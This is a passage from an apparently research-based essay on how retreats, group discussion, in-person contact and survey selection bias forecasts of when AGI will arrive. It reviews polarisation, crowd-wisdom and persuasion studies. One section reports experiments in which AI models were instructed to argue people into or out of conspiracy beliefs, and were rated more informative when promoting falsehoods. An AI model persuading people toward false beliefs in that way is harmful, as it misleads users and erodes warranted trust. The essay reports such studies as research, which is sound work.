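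These explanations predict different shifts at the retreat. If new arguments cause the shift, the estimates of guests who have all read the same essays should barely change, while a newcomer's could change a lot. If social comparison causes it, the well-read guests should shift too, even if nobody gives any reasons. For example, a guest who thought her median of 12 years was bold learns that it is the average in the room and starts saying 10. The estimate she gives at dinner should also shift more than the one she would write down privately.

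Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles on the question in 1986 and concluded that both processes operate, but that new arguments tend to have the larger effect. Arguments matter more when a question has a correct answer, the group wants to find it and people answer in private, while comparison matters more when the question is about values, the group wants harmony and people answer in public. AI timelines fall in between because there is a correct answer, but no one at the retreat can demonstrate it, and people usually give their medians out loud.

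Putting two opposing camps in the same group can separate the explanations. Social comparison should push the camps further apart, whereas exchanging arguments should bring them together, since each side hears reasons it did not know. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together. The groups also showed the usual polarisation, but it was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, which fits the argument explanation, because people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

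A third explanation is that people conform to an image of their group, which they form partly by contrast with outsiders. In a 1990 experiment by Hogg, Turner and Davidson, groups moved towards risk when they faced a cautious rival group and towards caution when they faced a risky one. If this applies to timelines, people who spend an evening mocking sceptics together could shorten their timelines even if nobody offers a reason to.

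Some polarisation is rational. Suppose five guests each start at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2040, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that doubles those odds, so they all arrive at the retreat at 67%. Once they have described their evidence to each other, the odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, so they should all leave at 97%. If all five had seen the same piece of evidence, they should still leave at 67%, and any further movement would be correlation neglect.

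Groups can also polarise for reasons other than pooling evidence. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and heard others talk about it. People who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. Someone who explains her new timeline to six people over a weekend may therefore come home with a more extreme one, although she has learned nothing from her own explanations.

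### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In the best-known demonstration with ordinary citizens, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) assembled 63 people in Colorado into ten small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, so participants talked with people who shared their politics. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after trying to agree on a group answer.

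The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. Sunstein has written that many of the Colorado Springs participants were close to neutral on a climate treaty before they talked and opposed it afterwards. Differences of opinion within each camp also shrank. The same three researchers reported in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that even the anonymous answers became more extreme and more alike. Participants were therefore not just changing what they said in front of the group.

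The study is a limited guide to AI timelines. The experimenters asked the groups to try to agree, which the hosts of a retreat rarely do. The questions were about policy, so no one can score the answers to show that either city ended up further from the truth. The Boulder groups may have become more extreme by learning good arguments.

In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The sum a jury awarded was systematically higher than the figure its median juror had favoured before the discussion. They attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people arguing for a higher award have an advantage over people arguing for a lower one.

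A similar asymmetry could affect timelines even in a group with balanced views. Someone who expects AGI soon can describe what a particular system did last month, while someone who expects it late may have only the general point that large projects tend to hit unforeseen obstacles, which is hard to make vivid even if it is sound. The advantage might go the other way in other settings, such as a university lunch, where the person asking for a precise mechanism may win every exchange with the person extrapolating a trend.

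### Deliberation with a random sample

The political scientist James Fishkin first described the deliberative poll in 1988, and its design avoids most of what happened in Colorado. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite its members to spend a day or more together. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the competing positions, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with each other. They then answer the original survey again in private.

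In 2019, *America in One Room* brought together 526 Americans chosen to represent the country's voters. Overall, participants moved towards the centre, and Fishkin and three colleagues reported in 2021 that the effect lasted at least a year. This is roughly what the experiments with opposing camps would suggest, since a random sample contains people who know the arguments on each side.

But deliberative polls don't always produce moderation. Between 1996 and 1998, Fishkin ran a series of them for electric utilities in Texas, and far more participants were willing to pay extra for renewable energy and energy efficiency afterward than before. The participants were not an enclave of environmentalists, and they had heard from competing experts. So a large shift in one direction after a weekend of discussion isn't proof of group bias, since it may mean that most people had not thought about the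 question before.

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways, including the sample, the moderators, the briefings and the lack of any pressure to agree. We can't tell from the comparison which difference matters most. Hiring a moderator for a retreat of like-minded guests would copy only one of these features, which may not be the important one.

### Exchanging numbers

A forecaster can also learn other people's medians without hearing their reasons. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, contrasts group polarisation with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, in which people judged aloud how far a point of light had moved. They held no discussion aimed at agreement, and their judgements converged on the middle instead of moving to an extreme.

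Convergence has a cost, which a standard identity makes clear. For any set of forecasts,

(average forecast − truth)² = average of (each forecast − truth)² − average of (each forecast − average forecast)².

The left side is the group's squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their forecasts. Suppose AGI is in fact 16 years away and three guests forecast 10, 20 and 30 years. The average is 20, so the group's squared error is 16. The members' average squared error is 82.7 and their diversity is 66.7. After comparing forecasts, they revise them to 18, 20 and 22. The members' average squared error falls to 18.7 and their diversity to 2.7, but the group's squared error is still 16. Two of the guests are now closer to the truth and the third hasn't moved, but someone who consults all three will hear a range of 18 to 22 years, which doesn't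 contain the right answer.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) observed something similar in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, a study of 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each quantity five times and earned money for every estimate that came close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

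When the students could see each other's estimates, the estimates became much less diverse, but the group's error changed little. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range. A range taken from the middle of the estimates typically had to include one more person on each side to contain the truth than in groups without contact. Yet even this mild contact was enough to make the students more confident. They had no reason to please anyone, since they never met and earned nothing for agreeing.

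*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy. It also cites a later analysis of the same data, which found that individual students had become more accurate, as follows from the identity when diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. Becker's dissertation includes a larger experiment, which he published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of candies in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where participants saw the average estimate of their contacts and could revise their own twice. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the rest one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group revised without seeing anyone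 else's estimates.

| Group | Change in the error of the group's mean | Change in the error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Equal connections | −10% | −12% |
| One central person, whose first estimate was in the direction of the truth | −43% | −48% |
| One central person, whose first estimate was in the other direction | +19% | +32% |
| No contact | No significant change | No significant change |

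In both kinds of network the spread of estimates fell by more than 40%, about as much as in Zurich, but the equal networks still became more accurate. People who started close to the truth revised less than people who started far away, even after Becker allowed for how far each person was from their contacts' average, which gave the more accurate people more influence. In the unequal networks, the result depended almost entirely on the central person, and accuracy did not reliably improve when averaged over all trials.

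Unlike the central people in the experiment, people who host retreats or write influential essays don't get their position at random. They may have earned it by being right before, or by being confident and interesting.

### When people talk

Text chat between strangers is much less immersive than dinner at a retreat, but it lets people exchange arguments. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared conversation with the exchange of numerical estimates alone. They recruited 4,000 people, divided them into 200 groups of 20, and had each person answer one question. Half the groups spent three minutes in a chat room. Members of the other groups spent the same time looking at each other's estimates and revising their own.

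Neither talking nor exchanging numbers clearly helped. The average estimate improved in 54% of the groups that talked and in 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers, and both figures are consistent with a 50% chance of improvement. This larger experiment did not reproduce the benefit that Becker had found in equal networks in 2017, and Becker and colleagues say that chance could explain the difference. The 2017 result is therefore a weak basis for telling people to share their numbers.

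Discussion improved the average estimate in 69% of groups where more than half of the members' first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but in only 40% of groups where fewer than half were. Which side most members started on made little difference in groups that only exchanged numbers.

This seems to happen because a few people dominate a conversation. Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so the most talkative member was about as likely to pull the group toward the truth as a member picked at random.

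Timelines usually have a long tail of late dates. Suppose five people have medians of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 65 years. Their mean is 20, and four of the five are below it. Whoever dominates the discussion will probably be one of those four, so the mean will probably fall, even if no one makes an argument. The lower mean will be more accurate if AGI is 12 years away and less accurate if it is 30 years away. Anyone comparing a group's forecasts before and after a meeting should therefore look at the group's median, here 10 years, as well as the mean.

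In the same situation, a dominant voice can sometimes help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with influence concentrated in a few people when the first estimates had a long tail, and with equal influence otherwise. A few wild guesses can ruin a plain average, but the people who make them are rare and so unlikely to have the most influence. The benefit depends partly on the use of an average, and taking the median is a simpler way to protect against wild guesses.

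A few small discussion groups may estimate more accurately than a large crowd of individuals. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people. Audience members first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then split into groups of five, talked, and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individuals' first estimates.

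Those groups could not hear each other. Discussion made estimates more similar within each group but not between groups, so averaging several groups' estimates still cancelled errors. A conference could in principle copy this by having separate tables discuss a forecast before anyone presents to the whole room. Most conferences instead start with the keynote, so everyone has heard the same talk before the table discussions begin.

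### Like-minded groups with a factual question

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, a 2019 study led by Becker, had Democrats and Republicans estimate politically charged facts, such as the number of undocumented immigrants in the United States. Participants exchanged estimates only with members of their own party. Their estimates became more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together although they had no contact. This contrasts with the Colorado results, which suggest that people who share a view should make each other less accurate.

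This is the most encouraging experimental result for the retreat, since it suggests that a group with a shared bias doesn't always amplify it. But the participants exchanged only numbers, not arguments. In GW School of Media and Public Affairs' *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Centola, the study's senior author, credits "properly designed social media networks", and few retreat hosts design the dinner conversation. Each party also includes some people who know roughly how many immigrants there are, and the group's estimate improves if they hold firm while others revise. It is less clear who has comparable knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

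The form in which people share their judgments may matter as much as whom they talk to. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, participants judged whether news items were true. Some saw their peers' judgments as true or false, while others saw them as probabilities. Exchanging probabilities increased accuracy and reduced the differences between Republicans and Democrats. A probability shows how sure someone is, while a true-or-false verdict hides that uncertainty, which allows the information cascades described in the previous section to form. A retreat guest who says "I'm at 55% by 2035, and I was at 45% last year" therefore gives the forecaster more information than one who says he has short timelines.

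### Forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project provides the strongest evidence that discussion can improve real forecasts. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran the project, which competed against four other university teams in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of geopolitical events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in teams that shared information and explained their reasoning online.

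*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that the teams' forecasts were more accurate. Teams were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, and better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the teams' advantage in the first year at 23%. Training in probability also improved accuracy. After the first year, the organisers put the best 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, into elite teams, which did better still.

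The organisers assigned people to ordinary teams at random, so differences in ability probably don't explain the advantage of teamwork. Random assignment also kept people from choosing teams they already agreed with. Team members had months to look things up and correct each other, mostly in writing. The organisers warned them about groupthink and encouraged them to question each other's reasoning. Above all, most questions resolved within months and everyone received a score, so teammates could learn to give less weight to someone who spoke confidently but was often wrong.

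The elite teams are harder to interpret. Their members were the most accurate forecasters, knew they had been accurate, and now worked with others like themselves, so we can't attribute their success to teamwork alone. AI companies also gather people with strong records and let them share what they know, but those records are usually in building AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting AI progress.

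### What a retreat has and lacks

Initial disagreement is the condition with the broadest support, since mixed groups in the laboratory converged while like-minded citizens in Colorado moved further from the other side. AI gatherings usually meet this condition only in part. Guests may argue about whether AGI is 3 or 12 years away, with nobody present who would say 50. A wide range of opinions also doesn't guarantee independent thinking. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* reports that when groups tried to reach a non-binding consensus through discussion, those with more varied opinions herded more. People who are unsure and see no clear majority may be especially ready to follow someone else.

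Organisers of a weekend gathering could easily collect independent forecasts by asking everyone to write one down before the first session. Without these, they cannot tell whether the weekend changed anyone's mind, and they lose the diverse set of forecasts that would have made the best average. Few social weekends begin this way, though, and even private forecasts collected on the first evening would be only partly independent, because many guests will have read each other's forecasts online long before they arrive.

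Most gatherings offer little incentive to be accurate. The experimenters in Zurich, by contrast, paid for estimates within 40% of the truth, and paid more for closer ones. A guest who gives a date for AGI gains almost nothing that weekend by being right, but may gain a good deal by being interesting or seeming to know what is happening inside a company. Some guests do stake a lot on their timelines through investments or career choices, which encourages them to think carefully beforehand and perhaps to defend their view afterwards.

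Forecasters get no feedback on the date of AGI, but they can get it on smaller questions, such as what score the next model will get on a particular test. People who meet regularly can use that feedback to learn which of them forecasts well. A group that records how its members' forecasts turn out resembles a Good Judgment team more than a group that discusses only the distant future does.

Talking can reveal more at a retreat than it could in most of these experiments. Everyone who looked at the jar of candies saw the same jar, so they could learn little from each other beyond their guesses. At a retreat, an AI researcher may have seen results that nobody else in the room has. Becker and colleagues note that conversation can be better than exchanging numbers when one member has valuable information, since a number alone doesn't show the reasons for it. If our forecaster's dinner companion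 can describe an experiment that surprised him, the laboratory results probably understate what she can gain by talking to him.

### From jars of candies to dates decades ahead

Experimenters choose questions with known answers so that they can score the responses, but this makes the questions unlike AGI timelines. When people guess the number of objects in a jar, some guess too high and others too low. Forecasts of AGI rest on the same few trends in computing power and the same few ideas about what intelligence requires, so their errors are correlated. Adding participants would not fix this, and discussion is no better than averaging at revealing a mistake that everyone shares.

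Becker's equal networks benefited because people who were close to the truth tended to hold firm, but this mechanism may also fail for AGI forecasts. When people estimate something familiar, those who know the subject have some sense that they do. AGI forecasters have no such experience to draw on, so the people who refuse to budge at a retreat may simply be stubborn.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated people who cared only about accuracy but had little information about how reliable their sources were. They still polarised, partly because of the network and partly because they followed the common practice of trusting sources whose reports fit their existing beliefs. The two causes made each other worse, and the effect grew with the size of the network. Real people have other ways of checking a source, but fewer than usual when the source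 is predicting a date decades away.

The Good Judgment Project comes closer because its participants forecast real events whose outcomes no one could look up. But most of its questions closed within a year, so its results can't show whether teams would keep their advantage on 20-year forecasts. A forecaster on such a team soon learns if a trusted colleague has been overconfident. If the retreat has made our forecaster overconfident about AGI in 2045, she may act on that forecast for most of her career before she finds out.

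## Experiments on persuasion in person

Our forecaster could have stayed at home and read the essay that many of the guests had read. If the essay alone would have shortened her timeline by ten years, the weekend added nothing. If meeting the guests moved her further than their arguments would have on paper, it matters whether a guest told her something that no essay contains or she just found it harder to dismiss someone in person.

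Researchers comparing in-person contact with writing have measured different outcomes, including what people cite, what they agree to do and what attitudes they report. Only some of these outcomes involve a change of belief.

### Conference talks and later citations

People who go to a talk are usually already interested in its subject, so they might have used its ideas even if they had missed it. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, avoided this problem by using scheduling conflicts between conference talks. Their data came from Confer, an app that let attendees mark the papers they liked and gave them a personal schedule of talks. The data covered 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020, with about 2,500 users and 6,000 papers. Attendees could also read the papers online.

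Suppose two people mark the same paper. One has marked nothing else in that 15-minute slot, so she is free to see the talk. The other has also marked a rival talk at the same time and can see only one of them. Both were interested in the paper and both can read it at home, but the second person has about half the chance of hearing it presented. Teplitskiy and colleagues modelled the chance that a person cites a paper within two years as

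(how often people cite that paper) + (how often that person cites papers) + τ/(1 + n),

where n is the number of clashing talks and τ is the effect of being free to attend. The first two terms allow for good papers that everyone cites and for people who cite a lot.

Attendees would cite 2.4% of the papers they had marked if they had no chance of seeing the talks and 3.9% if they had no scheduling conflicts, an estimated effect (τ) of 1.5 percentage points. They also cited more of the papers they had never marked but could have heard presented while in the room for another talk. The share of these papers they cited rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, and these papers accounted for about 30% of all the extra citations.

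Merit cannot explain these differences, because the comparison is between people with different schedules for the same paper. Chance therefore has some influence on which ideas researchers use. Our forecaster may likewise come home thinking about the argument she heard at dinner rather than an equally good one in a paper she never opened.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Some attendees may have cleared their schedules for the talks they most wanted to see, so Teplitskiy and colleagues repeated the analysis using only talks that had a clash. The estimate for marked papers rose from 1.5 to 4.3 points. They suggest that younger researchers, who mark more papers, are more affected by talks, but a change that large makes it hard to trust any one figure. The data also show only who was free to attend, and attending a talk probably has a larger effect than being free to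 attend it.

Teplitskiy and colleagues describe an earlier study by de Leon and McQuillin (2018), which used the sudden cancellation of a large political science conference. Being on the programme of a conference that went ahead increased a paper's chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. But the cancellation removed both the talks and the dinners, so de Leon and McQuillin couldn't tell which had mattered.

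People sometimes cite a paper to disagree with it, so a citation doesn't show that they believe it. Talks also had little detectable effect on citations of papers far from an attendee's own research, perhaps because people rarely have occasion to cite such papers, however convincing they found them. The citation data show that attendance helps an idea get into people's work, but not that it makes the idea more credible to them.

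### Agreeing to a request

Experiments on requests show the largest advantage for meeting in person. In the first study in *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face on campus or by email with a similar script. Students who asked in person got an average of 7.15 agreements, and those who emailed got 0.21, a ratio of 34 to 1.

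Much of that gap may reflect unopened emails rather than differences in persuasion. The second study comes closer to a fair comparison. People who had already agreed to complete a short questionnaire for $1 were then asked to proofread a document for free. In person, 5.43 out of seven agreed, compared with 2.43 out of seven by email. The email figure comes from only the 44 people who replied, out of 210 contacted, and they were presumably more obliging than those who ignored the message.

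People approached in person trusted the requester more and felt more awkward about refusing. The requesters had expected refusal to be more awkward in person, but they predicted almost the same number of acceptances either way. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of a 2022 follow-up by the same two researchers, asking in person also worked better than every other channel, and richer channels worked better than email.

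A person who agrees to proofread a document hasn't changed her mind about anything. The nearest equivalent at the retreat is our forecaster's behavior in front of the others, such as nodding along to a claim or giving a shorter median than she would write down alone. But the difference in trust could affect her beliefs too. If a guest says that his company's unpublished results are remarkable, she can't check, so how far she updates depends on how much she trusts him.

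Even the appearance of a body can influence what people choose. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an online experiment with 576 Americans, people who talked to an animated AI character chose more sustainable products immediately afterwards than people who talked to a text chatbot. This experiment also tested choices rather than beliefs, and an animated character is a poor substitute for meeting someone in person.

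### Hearing a view instead of reading it

Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, kept the content much more constant. In one experiment, they recorded eight voters explaining which candidate they supported in the 2016 US presidential primaries. Another 607 people watched one of the videos, listened to only the audio, read a transcript, or read a statement that the same voter had written.

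Schroeder and colleagues mainly studied how thoughtful and fully human the voter seemed. When people disagreed with a voter, they rated him higher on traits such as rationality and refinement if they had heard him than if they had not (0.71 versus 0.19 on a scale from −3 to 3). They also found him more persuasive (2.49 versus 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6). Adding video to the voice made no significant difference. Judging by this experiment alone, hearing a retreat guest on a podcast might influence people as much as seeing him speak.

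The persuasion result is weaker evidence than it looks. Schroeder and colleagues treated it as exploratory, and their measure averaged four ratings, only one of which was how much people's own beliefs had changed. People also rated how persuasive the message was, how hard the voter had thought and how rational his beliefs were. Someone could give high ratings on those three without changing their opinion.

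It is also unclear whether the voice created a bias or removed one. Readers may underrate people they disagree with. If so, a sceptic who has only read the retreat's guests online could judge them more fairly after hearing them. Alternatively, a confident voice may make a weak argument sound carefully thought out. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need speakers whose reasoning was known to be good or bad.

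### Ten minutes on the doorstep

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla measured attitudes over a longer period in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), a field experiment in Miami. They recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then sent canvassers to their homes. They assigned half the voters to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. In all, 501 people came to the door. In the conversation about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to relate it to the experience of transgender people.

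Voters who had this conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than voters who had not, as measured on a survey scale known as a feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the two groups of voters was still there three months later. Those who had the conversation were also more likely to support a law against discrimination once the survey explained what "transgender" meant, and this difference remained after voters watched an advertisement attacking such laws.

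So a short conversation with a stranger can change attitudes for months. But Broockman and Kalla varied only the conversation. The recycling group also had a canvasser at the door, so the experiment can't show how much the canvasser's presence contributed.

In an experiment on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants that the pair published in 2020, canvassers' face-to-face conversations had no effect when they relied on arguments alone. Otherwise identical conversations that included a non-judgemental exchange of personal stories reduced hostility for at least four months. This suggests that a guest's story of why he gave up his career might affect our forecaster more than the guest's graph of computing power. But a belief about a date is very different from warmth towards a group of people, so stories may affect it less.

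### Persuasion by text alone

People can also change their minds durably without meeting anyone. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then exchanged typed messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against that theory. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

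In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. When participants in the first study answered again after ten days and after two months, their average belief had not significantly recovered.

These figures predate a correction. In June 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern, which Phelan attributes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* to inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September, covering 2,044 people. The average reduction is still about 20%, and the effect is still present after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy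 theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect also occurs when people think the AI is human. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

At a retreat, people can raise their own objections and get answers, which they can also do in a typed conversation but not with an essay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults changed their political opinions 41% more after a conversation with one AI model than after reading a 200-word message it had written, and 52% more with another model. However, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a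 randomised trial, found no significant difference between a chatbot and a single written message, although both made people more willing to be screened than no message did.

How long the effects last varies widely. Between 36% and 42% of the change in political opinions remained after a month, compared with nearly all of the change in conspiracy beliefs after two months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that only 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when the researchers contacted people again. In one of its studies, the AI competed with professional charity canvassers, who had to type instead of talking face to face. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

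A forecaster therefore can't identify bias by waiting to see whether an update fades, because people forget good evidence and can hold on to conclusions they reached for bad reasons.

Feeling well informed is a poor guide too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy, and came away trusting AI more. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so keeping to accurate information does limit what people can persuade others of.

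### What carries over to AI timelines

None of these experiments measured AI timelines, so they can't show how much of our forecaster's ten-year update came from meeting the guests in person. They do make some effect plausible. She will probably make more use of ideas she heard in the room, and she may find it harder to disagree aloud.

The figures from these studies are not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect. The 34-to-1 ratio for requests is almost no evidence about beliefs, and a person may be readier to fill in a stranger's questionnaire than to revise a forecast that affects her career. The results with chatbots show that people can be persuaded without another person present. They don't show whether presence adds anything, because the researchers didn't compare the chatbot with the same conversation in person.

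The organisers of an oversubscribed retreat could measure the effect directly by choosing guests by lottery. Every applicant would write down a forecast before the retreat and another a few months later. Some unsuccessful applicants would receive recordings and notes of everything said, and the rest would receive nothing. Comparing the guests' forecasts with those of the applicants who received the recordings would show what attendance added to the content of the talks and conversations.

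That difference still wouldn't automatically be bias, because guests can ask questions and people watching a recording can't. The organisers would also need forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or so. If the guests changed their views more than the others and also became more accurate, attending in person would have helped them. If their accuracy didn't improve, persuasion would be the more likely explanation for the larger change.

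## Surveys and collected predictions: who is asked and who answers

Even without such a lottery, our forecaster can compare the retreat with a survey of AI researchers. She couldn't tell from inside the room what the profession as a whole thought, but she ought to be able to learn it from a survey that reaches thousands of them.

Surveys have selection effects of their own, though. People who expect rapid AI progress have more reason to work on AI, and researchers choose whether to answer a survey. Careful survey design can reduce the bias from who answers, but it doesn't change who enters the field. Even if every AI researcher replied, the sample would still contain only people who had found AI promising enough to work on.

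### Who goes into AI

AI Impacts thinks this filter operates twice, first when people enter AI and again when they specialise in AGI. The most optimistic AI researchers are the most likely to specialise in AGI, since few people devote a career to something they think is a century away. Forecasts should therefore get earlier at each step, and they did in the collection of public predictions that AI Impacts examined. AGI researchers predicted dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn predicted dates several decades earlier than people outside the field, though the second comparison rests on small samples of people who were hard to classify.

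If selection caused the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, most of the error should be in the smaller group. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers forecast an average of 40 years, and the 100 of them who work on AGI average 20. The other 900 then average about 42, which is only about two years from the average of the whole field, while the AGI researchers' average is 20 years from it.

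But expertise could produce the same gap. People who work on AGI may have thought harder about what it requires than someone who spends her days improving medical image analysis. AI Impacts concedes this and adds that wishful thinking could make AGI researchers optimistic even if their views had been typical when they chose their careers. Futurists mostly lacked the researchers' technical knowledge but gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers, which counts a little against expertise as the whole explanation. However, only six of the predictions made since 2000 came from futurists.

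The collection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They had 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Since the predictions spanned about six decades, many people had evidently been choosing a date a comfortable number of years away rather than estimating how much work remained.

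Armstrong and Sotala also found no sign that experts' dates differed from those of non-experts. This can be consistent with the differences AI Impacts found, because the two analyses grouped people differently. The predictions since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Comparing experts with non-experts pools AGI researchers with their more cautious colleagues, and futurists with a much more cautious public. The two averages could therefore be close even if the four groups were decades apart.

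### Which predictions people publish

Collections like MIRI's also contain only what people chose to say in public. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about life in 2050 and each expect AI to arrive in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to, so a reader who collects predictions from all ten books will find only the early ones.

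People who compile predictions can add to the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The collection counted Kurzweil as making a prediction but not Kapor. In another case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collection recorded the people who chose "within 70 years" as predicting AI in 70 years and left out the others. That date came from the question and might not have matched what anyone in the group believed. AI Impacts has since tried to remove such errors.

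Publication can favour late dates too. People tend to speak up when they think others disagree with them, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible may write a book saying so. On balance, though, AI Impacts expects publication to favour early dates, and estimates very roughly that it makes the median prediction less than a decade too early. The estimate comes from comparing public statements with surveys, which should be less affected by this bias. Filling in a questionnaire takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. To learn what the profession thinks, our forecaster should therefore prefer a survey to the books her fellow guests recommend.

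### Four groups and one questionnaire

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so differences in wording can't explain differences in the answers. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, which they defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The PT-AI group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose audience included many critics of the field. The AGI group came from two conferences on AGI and its effects, held together in Oxford. The EETN group came from the Greek association for AI, and the TOP100 group came from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers.

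| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 10% chance | Median date for a 50% chance | Median date for a 90% chance | Mean date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

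The people at the AGI conferences gave a median date 8 to 10 years earlier than the other groups. AI Impacts would expect a gap in that direction, but this one is only about half the size of the gap in MIRI's collection. The Greek researchers (EETN) gave an earlier date than the AGI group for a 10% chance, so the AGI group was not the most optimistic about the near term. The AGI group differed most from PT-AI and EETN in the date for a 90% chance, so its members seem to have been more willing than those groups to rule out a very long delay.

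Even the 10-year gap between the medians of the AGI group and the most cited researchers is uncertain. It disappears if we compare means, which were 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the cited researchers. The means are also unreliable, because Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers can move a mean by decades. With only 29 replies from the cited researchers, a 10-year difference in medians could easily be due to chance.

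The response rates show more clearly how the choice to answer shaped the sample. AGI enthusiasts replied at more than twice the rate of the cited researchers and six times that of the Greek association. They made up a fifth of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but 42% of those who answered. The median for all four groups together was 2040, the same as the AGI group's own. If someone quotes 2040 as the view of AI experts, that figure depends heavily on who was keen to reply.

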